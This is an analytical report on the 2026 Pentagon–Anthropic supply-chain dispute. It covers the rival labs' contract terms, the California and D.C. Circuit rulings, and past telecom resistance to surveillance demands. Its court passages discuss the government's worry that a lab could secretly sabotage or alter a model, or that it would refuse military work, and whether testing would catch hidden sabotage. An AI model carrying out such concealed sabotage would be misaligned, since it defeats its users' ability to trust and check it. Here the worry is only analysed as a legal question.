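OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where existing rules require human control, and those rules give the department wide discretion. Senator Warren (2026) noted in a July letter to Hegseth that no law forbids the department to use lethal autonomous weapons. The department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but officials decide what is appropriate.

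The first of OpenAI's two answers is that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon can't weaken the limit by rewriting its policy. The published excerpt supports this most clearly for one directive on testing autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. The words about human control have no date attached, so it is unclear whether they are fixed in the same way.

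OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on board, and it supplies its models only through the cloud. This is a real obstacle for a drone that has lost its connection, but less of one if the drone stays connected. A model in a data centre could also pick targets for other weapons to strike. The safeguards against those uses are OpenAI's classifiers and its security-cleared staff.

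The surveillance terms improved quickly. The first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. It did not cover the lawful purchase of data, a concern of Amodei's. On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

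The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" mean the department could still gather information on Americans while looking for something else. But three days after blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon accepted this written limit on an otherwise legal activity, which weakens Hegseth's claim that no supplier may restrict lawful uses. The department could answer that OpenAI had accepted the principle of lawful use and that, as OpenAI reports, officials regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal anyway. If so, a clear ban in Anthropic's contract would also have restricted the department very little.

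OpenAI asked the government to offer the same terms to every lab, and told officials that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. Amodei, by contrast, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in his internal memo and wrote that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". He sent the memo on 27 February, before the deal's surveillance terms improved.

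OpenAI criticized other labs for having "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. This fairly describes Claude Gov, whose built-in monitor could not block anything. Anthropic asked for firmer promises and OpenAI kept more technical control, but a lab that wanted the best protection would ask for both.

Outsiders still cannot check most of OpenAI's account. In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that the company had released only snippets of the contract, and it later sued for the documents. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an updated contract among them called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the language, and that the final agreement leaves it out.

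A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard that. The outlet had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the file was marked as a draft. OpenAI's denial is specific and could well be true. Either way, the document suggests that the Pentagon wanted to change how the model itself behaved, which goes further than removing a term from a contract. If the model almost never refused, the lab would also lose a safeguard that works even when nobody there is watching.

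### Google, xAI and the rest

When Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified work in late April, it conceded more than OpenAI had. It agreed to let its AI be used for "any lawful government purpose" and, according to press accounts, to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own safety settings. Google told Axios it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied publicly that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language".

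In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported. But it also gave the Pentagon a general-purpose model with few enforceable limits, which the Pentagon may be able to use for some of the work Google declined.

Elon Musk's xAI had reached an agreement on classified use in February, days before Anthropic's deadline. Fortune (2026) reports that the agreement's terms were similar to Google's. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the common standard as "lawful operational use" but includes no contract language.

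| Company | Permitted use | Published limits on surveillance and weapons | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it offered) | Nearly all lawful uses | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trains the model but cannot monitor or block its use |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No deliberate surveillance of Americans; human control of weapons where law or policy requires it | OpenAI, through the cloud |
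| Google | Any lawful government purpose | A general commitment to human oversight | Google, but it reportedly adjusts them on request |
| SpaceX (xAI) and five others | Lawful operational use | None in the Pentagon's announcement | Not stated in the announcement |

Warren asked Hegseth for the full contracts and asked whether the department had offered any of the eight companies terms that it had denied to Anthropic. She also cited a report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give in. When The Intercept published its documents in September, it was still waiting for the classified-network contracts of every lab except OpenAI. Without those contracts, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was punished for demanding more than its rivals or for making its demands more publicly.

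Anthropic had not given in by the autumn. It lost in the appeals court in September and asked for a rehearing, and the request was still undecided on 20 November (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### Google's earlier refusal

Google had once been the company that refused the Pentagon. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

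Google's withdrawal was much easier than Anthropic's. Google finished the work it had agreed to do and then stopped. The Pentagon did not threaten to compel Google or to ban its other customers from dealing with it. The pressure came mainly from Google's own staff.

The immediate cost was small. The head of Google's cloud business told employees that the contract was worth $9 million, although leaked emails showed that colleagues had hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. A few months later Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, but it also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the refusal over Maven explains only part of that loss. The damage to the relationship did not last, and in 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for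 the cloud programme that replaced the failed contract.

Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that works closely with the military, took over a central part of it, and Amazon and Microsoft also contributed. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven software, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google's exit may have delayed the project, but it did not stop the military from getting the technology.

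The refusal had a longer effect on Google's own rules. In June 2018 the company published AI principles and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The promise stayed in Google's written policy until the company removed it in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but it no longer ruled out weapons.

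Google no longer had a published ban when it negotiated its 2026 deal. More than 600 employees signed a letter against the agreement, far fewer than had protested over Maven. Management told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military, and Fortune noted that management could now point to rivals that had accepted similar terms and to the risks of refusing. Anthropic's designation had made those risks much clearer.

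## Challenging the government in court

Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, five days after it received the two supply-chain notices. It filed two cases because the Pentagon had used two statutes. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review a decision made under section 4713, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Anthropic challenged the designation under the other statute, section 3252, in a federal district court in California, along with President Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to military contractors.

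Judge Rita Lin in California therefore reviewed nearly everything the government had done to the company, while three judges in Washington reviewed only its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The Washington dates below come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket.

| Date (2026) | Court | Event | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Both | Anthropic files | 0 |
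| 26 March | California | Lin grants a preliminary injunction | 17 |
| 8 April | Washington | Judges refuse a stay | 30 |
| 19 May | Washington | Oral argument | 71 |
| 27 August | California | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | 171 |
| 25 September | Washington | Anthropic loses, 2-1 | 200 |
| 13 October | Washington | Anthropic asks for a rehearing | 218 |

### Emergency protection

A company that wins after a year may already have lost its customers, so it usually asks for a preliminary injunction, which would block the government's action while the case goes on. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the company must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if a later award of money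 couldn't put it right. Lost sales don't normally qualify, but they can in a suit against a federal agency, because the law rarely lets a company recover damages from the agency.

The test for a stay, from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), is much the same, though the company has to make a "strong showing" that it will win. When the government is the opponent, judges treat the public interest and the harm to the government as one question.

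Lin granted an injunction after 17 days. She wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the case touched on "an important public debate" about military AI, but her injunction didn't settle it. The injunction restored the situation that existed before Trump's announcement and left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers lawfully. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, so the injunction remained in force.

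The Washington judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. In refusing, MeriTalk reports, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one business against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

Anthropic was likely to lose that comparison, because one company's revenue seldom outweighs a war. Lin compared different things, as she explained most fully in August. She counted the violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights as irreparable harm in itself, and she added the fear the measures had caused among other contractors and AI researchers. On the government's side, she found no evidence that the measures would avert a specific danger.

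Anthropic's fast win in one court may also have made emergency relief harder to get in the other. By 8 April, Lin had already suspended the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which is probably part of the reason the harm still before the Washington judges looked "contained".

### Speech or a refused contract term

On 27 August Lin granted summary judgment, a ruling a judge can make without a trial when the parties do not dispute the important facts. Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

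A company that alleges retaliation must prove that the First Amendment protects what it said, that the government's response was severe enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

Government lawyers argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, citing a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court treated a union's pay bargaining with a state as a matter of great public concern. Anthropic had been arguing publicly about how far the government should use frontier AI, a much larger subject than one contract. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others.

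To judge the government's motive, Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had complained in his risk memo that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the department. Lin found no concern about supply-chain risk in the government's record from before the dispute became public. Officials had also announced the punishment on social media before they began the formal process, which she thought made little sense unless they wanted to make an example of the company.

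The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. This did not persuade Lin, because the Pentagon had used Claude under the same limits for two years and had praised it.

Retaliation law gives the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), courts weigh an employee's right to speak against the employer's need to run an efficient service, and in 1996 the Supreme Court applied a similar test to contractors. Lin held that the test did not apply to Anthropic's case, because an ordinary customer can stop buying from a company but can't order every agency and military contractor to shun it. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that test, since the measures went far beyond what was needed to protect military systems from a poisoned model.

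At the July hearing, Lin asked a government lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not say yes or no. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), Lin called the government's position "really troubling" at the same hearing and said its record had got worse over time.

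Hostile remarks alone would not have won the case. Earlier in 2026, federal employees' unions lost a retaliation claim in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin. The hostile remarks there were in talking points accompanying an executive order, and the judges accepted that the president would have issued the order anyway on security grounds. Lin found this case different because Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into the orders themselves.

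In Washington, Katsas rejected the speech claim in an opinion that Rao joined. He wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term "that the Department deemed essential", not because it supported more AI regulation. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the panel's April order, in which the judges had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

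Katsas's one strong piece of evidence is that Hegseth offered on 24 February to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. If Hegseth had mainly wanted to punish the company for its criticism, a signature should not have satisfied him. But Katsas's summary of his reasons mentions only Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Lin was more concerned with the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand, and Michael's memo did give that criticism as a reason.

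Lin's finding is most convincing on the measures that went beyond Pentagon contracts. It is hard to believe that officials would have told every military contractor to abandon a company that had quietly declined a contract clause. They might well have excluded it from the Pentagon's own systems, though, and Katsas had to review only that kind of exclusion. The two rulings still conflict, because Lin also struck down the section 3252 designation, which had much the same effect as the exclusion Katsas reviewed.

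### Notice and a chance to answer

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before officials take something away. A damaged reputation triggers that right only if the company also lost a legal benefit, such as the right to compete for federal work. In the leading case, from 1971, officials posted notices naming people as excessive drinkers and barred shops from selling them alcohol.

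Lin relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense* (2026), which the Washington appeals court had decided nine days earlier. That court held that the Pentagon should have given a company notice and a chance to reply before listing it as a "Chinese military company". Lin saw no reason to give an American company less protection.

Lin thought advance notice would have made a practical difference. Michael's memo rested mainly on the fear that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and the company could easily have explained that this was impossible. Instead, it learned the factual basis for its designation only after it had sued. Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first and hearing objections later, but she found none here, because the Pentagon decides when to install each new model.

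Katsas found that the department had given Anthropic enough process because it had promptly notified the company, explained its reasons and then let the company contest the exclusion. Section 4713 allows the department to exclude a company before hearing its objections if an urgent national security interest requires it. In its emergency motion, Anthropic had pointed out that the department also wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent need to exclude it.

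The later chance to object had limited value. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider the designation and had received its decision by 4 June, more than two weeks after the judges heard argument. By then the designation had been in force for three months.

### Whether a refusal is a supply-chain risk

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hiding malicious code, and that an open disagreement about contract terms has nothing to do with them. Lawfare had made the same argument. Congress passed the law in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified networks, and wrote it with "espionage verbs" such as "sabotage" and "subvert."

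The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law required. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. He sent congressional committees six identical letters that left out the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the risk assessment, although the department's rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence.

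The government then changed its explanation during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off around a military operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk from new versions. Lin concluded that officials had chosen the designation first and looked for reasons afterwards. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order barring contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but never withdrew the order.

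Katsas was applying a different statute. Section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" might do to subvert a system, while section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Section 4713's definition is easier for the government to meet, so both judges could in theory be right about their own statutes. But both definitions refer to sabotage and to maliciously introducing an unwanted function, and Anthropic denies doing or planning either.

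Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon in three facts: Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, those restrictions had stopped government users more than once, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

Lin had discounted similar facts because Anthropic had fixed the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and had done nothing to stop the military operation. Katsas's facts show that a supplier's choices can hinder a customer, which is a good reason to choose another supplier. They are much weaker evidence of manipulation, because Anthropic had disclosed its limits.

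Henderson dissented. At the May argument she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Clearinghouse's summary of her dissent says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would have been a reason to vote with the majority, so the summary almost certainly omits a "not" by mistake.

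Party loyalty doesn't fully explain these votes. Bloomberg Government notes that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President Biden appointed Lin. But President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, who sided with Anthropic.

### The claim Anthropic lost in California

Anthropic also argued that Trump had no power to order every federal agency to stop using its products. The steel companies had won with a similar argument in 1952, but Lin rejected Anthropic's. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes in passing but brought no claim under any of them, and Lin held that this did not show the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

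The comparison with the steel mills was weak because Truman had taken over private businesses, while Trump was telling his own agencies what to buy. A president has much more obvious authority to do the second, at least when he isn't using it to punish someone. Anthropic still got most of what it wanted on this point, because Lin relied on retaliation and due process grounds to block the agencies from carrying out the order.

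On one of Anthropic's claims, Lin found that the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had unlawfully issued final orders to drop Claude. She ruled against Anthropic on that claim for five more agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that they had gone beyond interim steps.

### The next version of Claude

The hardest factual question in both cases was whether a supplier can endanger a system it cannot access. After the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, it argued that the danger lay in the new model that would eventually replace the installed one.

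Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas told the lawyers at the May argument to "forget about the concern about the kill switch" because the worry about an unpredictable model would remain. He also said that in three months AI would be "totally different from the AI of today". Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

Lin thought testing adequately addressed the risk of tampering. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before they approve it, using prompts that mimic the work it will do. If a new version fails, the Pentagon can keep the old one. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss tampering, and it did not claim that its own audit of Claude had found tampering.

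Katsas had the stronger argument about what is possible, since tests can miss a rare behaviour. Keeping the old version is also a poor long-term solution for an army whose opponents keep upgrading theirs. The buyer of such a system has to trust its maker to some extent. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges that trust was the main issue and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

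But Swingle's warning and Katsas's three facts mostly concern open restrictions. If Anthropic trained the next Claude to refuse more military work, testers would probably notice as soon as they tried that work. Tests are most likely to miss deliberate, hidden sabotage, and neither Lin, in reviewing the record, nor Katsas, in summarizing the Pentagon's reasons, identified any sign that Anthropic had planned it. The evidence therefore supports a risk that the Pentagon could largely manage, but the government had little evidence of hidden sabotage, the risk it could not manage, beyond the fact that all large models are opaque.

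The judges disagreed mainly about how much the Pentagon has to show before it acts. Lin wanted a specific reason to suspect this supplier, while Katsas thought it was enough to be uncertain whether the product would do what the customer wanted. Katsas's approach could apply to any frontier lab, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and none can prove what a model has learned.

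Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". He describes the Pentagon's problem fairly, but changing vendors would have solved it.

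### What the California win was worth

Lin's first injunction gave Anthropic most of the practical benefit it got from suing. It stopped the government-wide ban and the order to contractors 27 days after officials announced them. Civilian agencies could use Claude again, and a company that made parts for the military could buy Claude for its own office without fear of losing its contracts. The August ruling made that protection permanent. The government asked Lin to pause the new injunction for a week, but she refused because the government had followed the first one for five months without identifying any harm.

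The rulings did not restore Anthropic's military business. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendor and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. The section 4713 designation also stayed in force throughout, so contractors still could not use Claude on Pentagon work. Under the schedule it set in March, the department was due to finish removing Claude by 2 September, three weeks before the Washington court ruled, so other products would probably have been in place even if Anthropic had won there.

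Customers also became more cautious after the September ruling. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by attorneys at Blank Rome, advises contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Some companies may stop just to avoid tracking which staff are working on which contract. A narrow exclusion can therefore cost a supplier civilian business that the law doesn't restrict.

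Neither case is necessarily over. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full Washington court to rehear its case. The company argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says he skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

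The full court seldom agrees to rehear a case, but Morse thinks it probably will here. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. As of 20 November, it had not decided whether to rehear this one.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. An appeal against her August judgment would also go there. Neither appeals court has to follow the other. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin and the Washington ruling stood, the government's power to exclude a critical supplier would depend on which statute it chose, and the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take the case.

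### Preparing for a lawsuit before the dispute

Amodei's public refusal on 26 February became part of Anthropic's best legal claim, but it also exposed the company to punishment, and Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the next day. A lab that refuses in private is less likely to be punished publicly, but if it is, it will find retaliation harder to prove. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising their disputes with the Pentagon. A lab that decides to speak publicly should do so because the public needs to know, and should expect to lose the contract.

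The written record helped Anthropic more than its public arguments did. Three months of respectful emails, repeatedly offering to help the Pentagon change vendors, made it hard to portray the company as a likely saboteur. Michael's note that the two sides were "very close" hurt the government's case for the same reason. Anthropic's record was weakest on the 4 December meeting, because the two sides still disagree about what the company said there about exceptions to its limits. A short email that evening stating what the company had offered could have prevented much of that dispute.

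Labs also need to be careful in internal messages. Amodei attacked the Pentagon's honesty in a memo to staff that leaked, and the government used it as evidence of hostility. Lin gave the memo no weight because the press published it after the designation, but a leak a few days earlier could have strengthened the Pentagon's case.

A lab should explain early and in writing what it can and cannot do to a model after delivery. Anthropic explained this in sworn statements to Lin's court, and the government did not rebut them. Government lawyers objected that the company should have sent the explanation to the department first. Lin rejected the objection because Anthropic had not known what it was accused of, but any lab can now anticipate the accusation. A lab could attach the explanation to its contract and agree on how the customer will test each new version.

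Judges defer most to the government when it acts as a customer in wartime. Anthropic lost in Washington despite fifteen outside briefs supporting it, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers and another from employees of OpenAI and Google. A lab therefore has a better chance if it concedes the Pentagon's right to stop buying and challenges anything beyond that, such as a ban covering other agencies or an order to private companies. It should also bring evidence that the government's action harms others, because the Washington judges gave little weight to one company's lost revenue.

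## What happened when phone, email and device companies resisted

Anthropic's two lawsuits are still open, and nobody fought the June order to a ruling. Phone, email and device companies have a longer record because governments demanded their customers' call logs, messages and encryption keys well before frontier labs existed, and some refused. Of five well-documented disputes, four are over.

| Company | What the government wanted | What the company did | Penalty it faced | Result |
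|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, from 2001 | Call records without a court order | Refused | None in law; it allegedly lost contracts | Reportedly stayed out of the programme |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Help with surveillance without individual warrants | Refused, then fought in a secret court | At least $250,000 a day, doubling weekly | Lost and complied |
| Lavabit, 2013 | Its encryption keys | Stalled, handed them over and closed | $5,000 a day | Lost its appeal |
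| Apple, 2016 | Software to help unlock an iPhone | Asked the judge to cancel the order | Contempt of court, if it lost and still refused | The FBI got in another way |
| Apple, from 2025 | Access to encrypted backups | Withdrew the feature in Britain and sued | A court injunction | Undecided |

### Qwest and the carriers that complied

In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA had been collecting records of tens of millions of Americans' phone calls. The records showed who had called whom, but not what was said. The newspaper reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had begun handing them over shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that Qwest, the main local phone company in much of the western United States, had refused.

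The NSA had asked Qwest for the records without ordering it to provide them. Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, asked whether the agency had a warrant or other legal authority. According to his lawyer's statement, quoted by CBS News, he learned that the agency had none and that officials were disinclined "to use any legal process", including the special court for intelligence surveillance. Nacchio concluded that handing over the records would break telecommunications privacy law.

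Qwest could refuse without suing or breaking any law, but it may still have lost government contracts as a result. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* reports former CEO Nacchio's allegation that the NSA and other agencies denied the company contracts after he turned down a proposal in February 2001, months before the 9/11 attacks. But he made the allegation while fighting insider trading charges, and it supported his defence that he had expected secret government work to lift Qwest's results. The trial judge ruled the matter irrelevant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*, so no court tested the allegation. A jury convicted Nacchio in 2007.

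It is also uncertain which companies complied. Michigan Public's *Phone Companies Distance Themselves from NSA* (2006) reported that AT&T said it had an obligation to assist the government, while Verizon and BellSouth denied handing over calling data. Verizon worded its denial narrowly. Its statement, quoted in eWeek's *Verizon Denies Sending Records to NSA*, described the three businesses it had owned since 2001, which did not include MCI, a long-distance carrier it had bought four months earlier. USA Today later said it could not confirm that Verizon or BellSouth had a contract with the NSA.

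Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the carriers over this and other surveillance. Federal privacy law lets a customer claim at least $1,000 for an unlawful disclosure, so losing could have cost a carrier billions. In July 2008 Congress passed a surveillance law whose Section 802 protected companies from being sued for helping the intelligence agencies, but only if the attorney general certified that they qualified (JURIST, *US appeals court upholds telecom company immunity law*, 2011).

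A carrier could qualify for immunity if it had received a written assurance that the surveillance was lawful and authorised by the president, or if it had not helped at all. The attorney general didn't have to say publicly which of these applied, so the dismissals never revealed which carriers had helped. Attorney General Michael Mukasey issued the certificates as soon as the law passed, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The customers argued that Congress had interfered with the courts, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2011), nearly six years after the first suit.

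Retroactive immunity gives companies a reason to comply with requests of doubtful legality. Qwest refused and, if Nacchio is right, lost business. The carriers that complied paid legal bills for years and then received immunity. A lab shouldn't count on the same outcome, because it would need both an act of Congress and an attorney general willing to certify that the lab qualified. But the carriers' immunity depended on having the government's claim of legality in writing, and a lab that gets an informal request can ask a named official for a similar written statement before it decides whether to comply.

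Qwest's refusal probably protected its customers' privacy only partially, because when a Qwest customer phoned an AT&T customer, AT&T also had a record of the call.

### Yahoo's fight in a secret court

The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence direct a communications company to help spy on people the officials reasonably believed to be outside the United States, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo received such directives and refused to comply because it thought they violated its customers' Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches. In November, the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to force Yahoo to comply.

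That court ruled for the government on 25 April 2008. ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), by the lawyers who represented Yahoo, reports that they could not read the decision until four days later, and could not take notes. They received a copy on 5 May, and the government wanted to know that same day whether Yahoo would comply. Yahoo appealed and asked for a stay.

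On 9 May the US Department of Justice asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt if the court refused a stay and Yahoo still did not comply within 24 hours. Its motion, *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. The court refused the stay the same day, and Yahoo filed a report on its compliance on 14 May.

A fine that doubles weekly soon becomes impossible to pay. ZwillGen's lawyers calculated that Yahoo's fine would have been more than $25 million for the first month and more than $400 million for the second. In the thirteenth week, the total would have passed Yahoo's 2008 revenue, which the NZ Herald gives as $7.2 billion. By 22 August, when the appeals court ruled, Yahoo would have owed more than $50 billion.

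The Justice Department later defended the motion by pointing out that it had sought penalties only after Yahoo lost in court. That is fair, since Yahoo defied the directives for about five months while it argued against them, and the government sought no fine in that time. But the fine made it impossible for Yahoo to keep refusing during the appeal. Even if it had won in August, the government would already have had more than three months of Yahoo customers' messages.

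Yahoo lost the appeal as well. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2014), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review held that this kind of surveillance needed no traditional warrant and that its safeguards made it reasonable. Besides the file they shared with Yahoo, the judges had a longer, classified one that Yahoo's lawyers first saw six years later. It contained an earlier ruling on the same surveillance procedures and a sworn statement from the director of national intelligence that a stay "could cause great harm to the United States".

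Yahoo did win one argument. Both courts rejected the government's claim that the company could challenge the directives only on the basis of its own rights, not its customers'. Congress then wrote a provider's right to bring such a challenge into the 2008 surveillance law. Without provider challenges, ZwillGen argues, nobody could have contested the directives until prosecutors used the results against a defendant, because customers didn't know about the surveillance. A lab that receives a demand for chat records would want the same right, and should check whether the statute behind the demand provides it.

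Yahoo's loss in court weakened other companies' position. With the court's permission, officials showed documents from the case to other technology firms to persuade them to hand over data, according to a Washington Post report cited in the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Companies that doubted the law could no longer tell officials that no court had upheld it.

The court removed Yahoo's name from the redacted opinion it published in January 2009, which FindLaw reproduces. The government had marked its contempt motion to stay secret until 2033. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents that listed Yahoo as a participant in the agency's surveillance, and at first the company could not tell its users that it had fought. Yahoo later asked for the record to be opened, and the government released more than 1,500 pages in September 2014.

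### Lavabit's keys

Ladar Levison owned Lavabit, a small email company that sold privacy, and ran it more or less alone. On 28 June 2013 a magistrate judge authorised the FBI to collect data about one customer's emails as they passed through, such as the addresses and times but not the contents, and ordered Lavabit to give whatever technical help the FBI needed. The customer's name is sealed, but in 2016 the government released court papers and forgot to black out Edward Snowden's email address.

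Lavabit encrypted the traffic between its customers and its servers, so the FBI could not pick out the target's data without a key. According to the Fourth Circuit's *In re Under Seal* (2014), Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, told agents that he would not "defeat [his] own system". A second order the same day required him to provide the data unencrypted, but he ignored the FBI's calls for eleven days.

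On 13 July he made a reasonable offer to collect the target's data himself and pass it on, which would have kept the keys private. But his terms were unreasonable. He wanted $2,000 for the work, and would deliver the data when the 60-day order ended or when his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and would have had no way to check what he sent.

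The government then got a warrant for Lavabit's encryption keys. Levison appeared in court without a lawyer and agreed to let the FBI install its device, but objected to handing over the keys because that would expose all of Lavabit's secure traffic. The FBI installed the device, but it collected nothing useful. On 1 August the judge ordered Levison to surrender the keys by 5 p.m. the next day. Just before the deadline, he gave the FBI an 11-page printout of the keys in 4-point type that was largely illegible. The judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day from 5 August. Two days later Levison provided usable keys and then shut Lavabit down, telling customers he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people".

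Levison's best legal argument was that the surveillance statute required a company to help install a device, not to give up keys that protected everyone else. The Fourth Circuit refused to consider it because he had never made it in the lower court. There he had offered only one sentence about the harm to his network, and his lawyer had conceded that the government was entitled to the information. The appeal judges called his objection a "vague statement of personal preference". They didn't accept as an excuse that he had no lawyer at some of the hearings or that the subject was important.

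So the ruling settled very little about encryption. Lawfare's *Fourth Circuit Decision in Lavabit* calls it "less than it seems" because it left open whether an investigator's demand can override the security of other users. Levison had a strong case and lost it through delay and poor paperwork. If he had offered on the first day to collect the data himself for free and let the FBI check his work, the judge might never have ordered him to hand over the keys.

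The FBI lost six weeks of data while Levison stalled, and once he closed the company, there was no live service to monitor. Closing also protected customers' future messages from anyone holding the keys. But more than 400,000 people lost their email service because of an order about one of them. A frontier lab could close a product or leave a contract, but it has too many customers and investors to shut down entirely, as Levison did.

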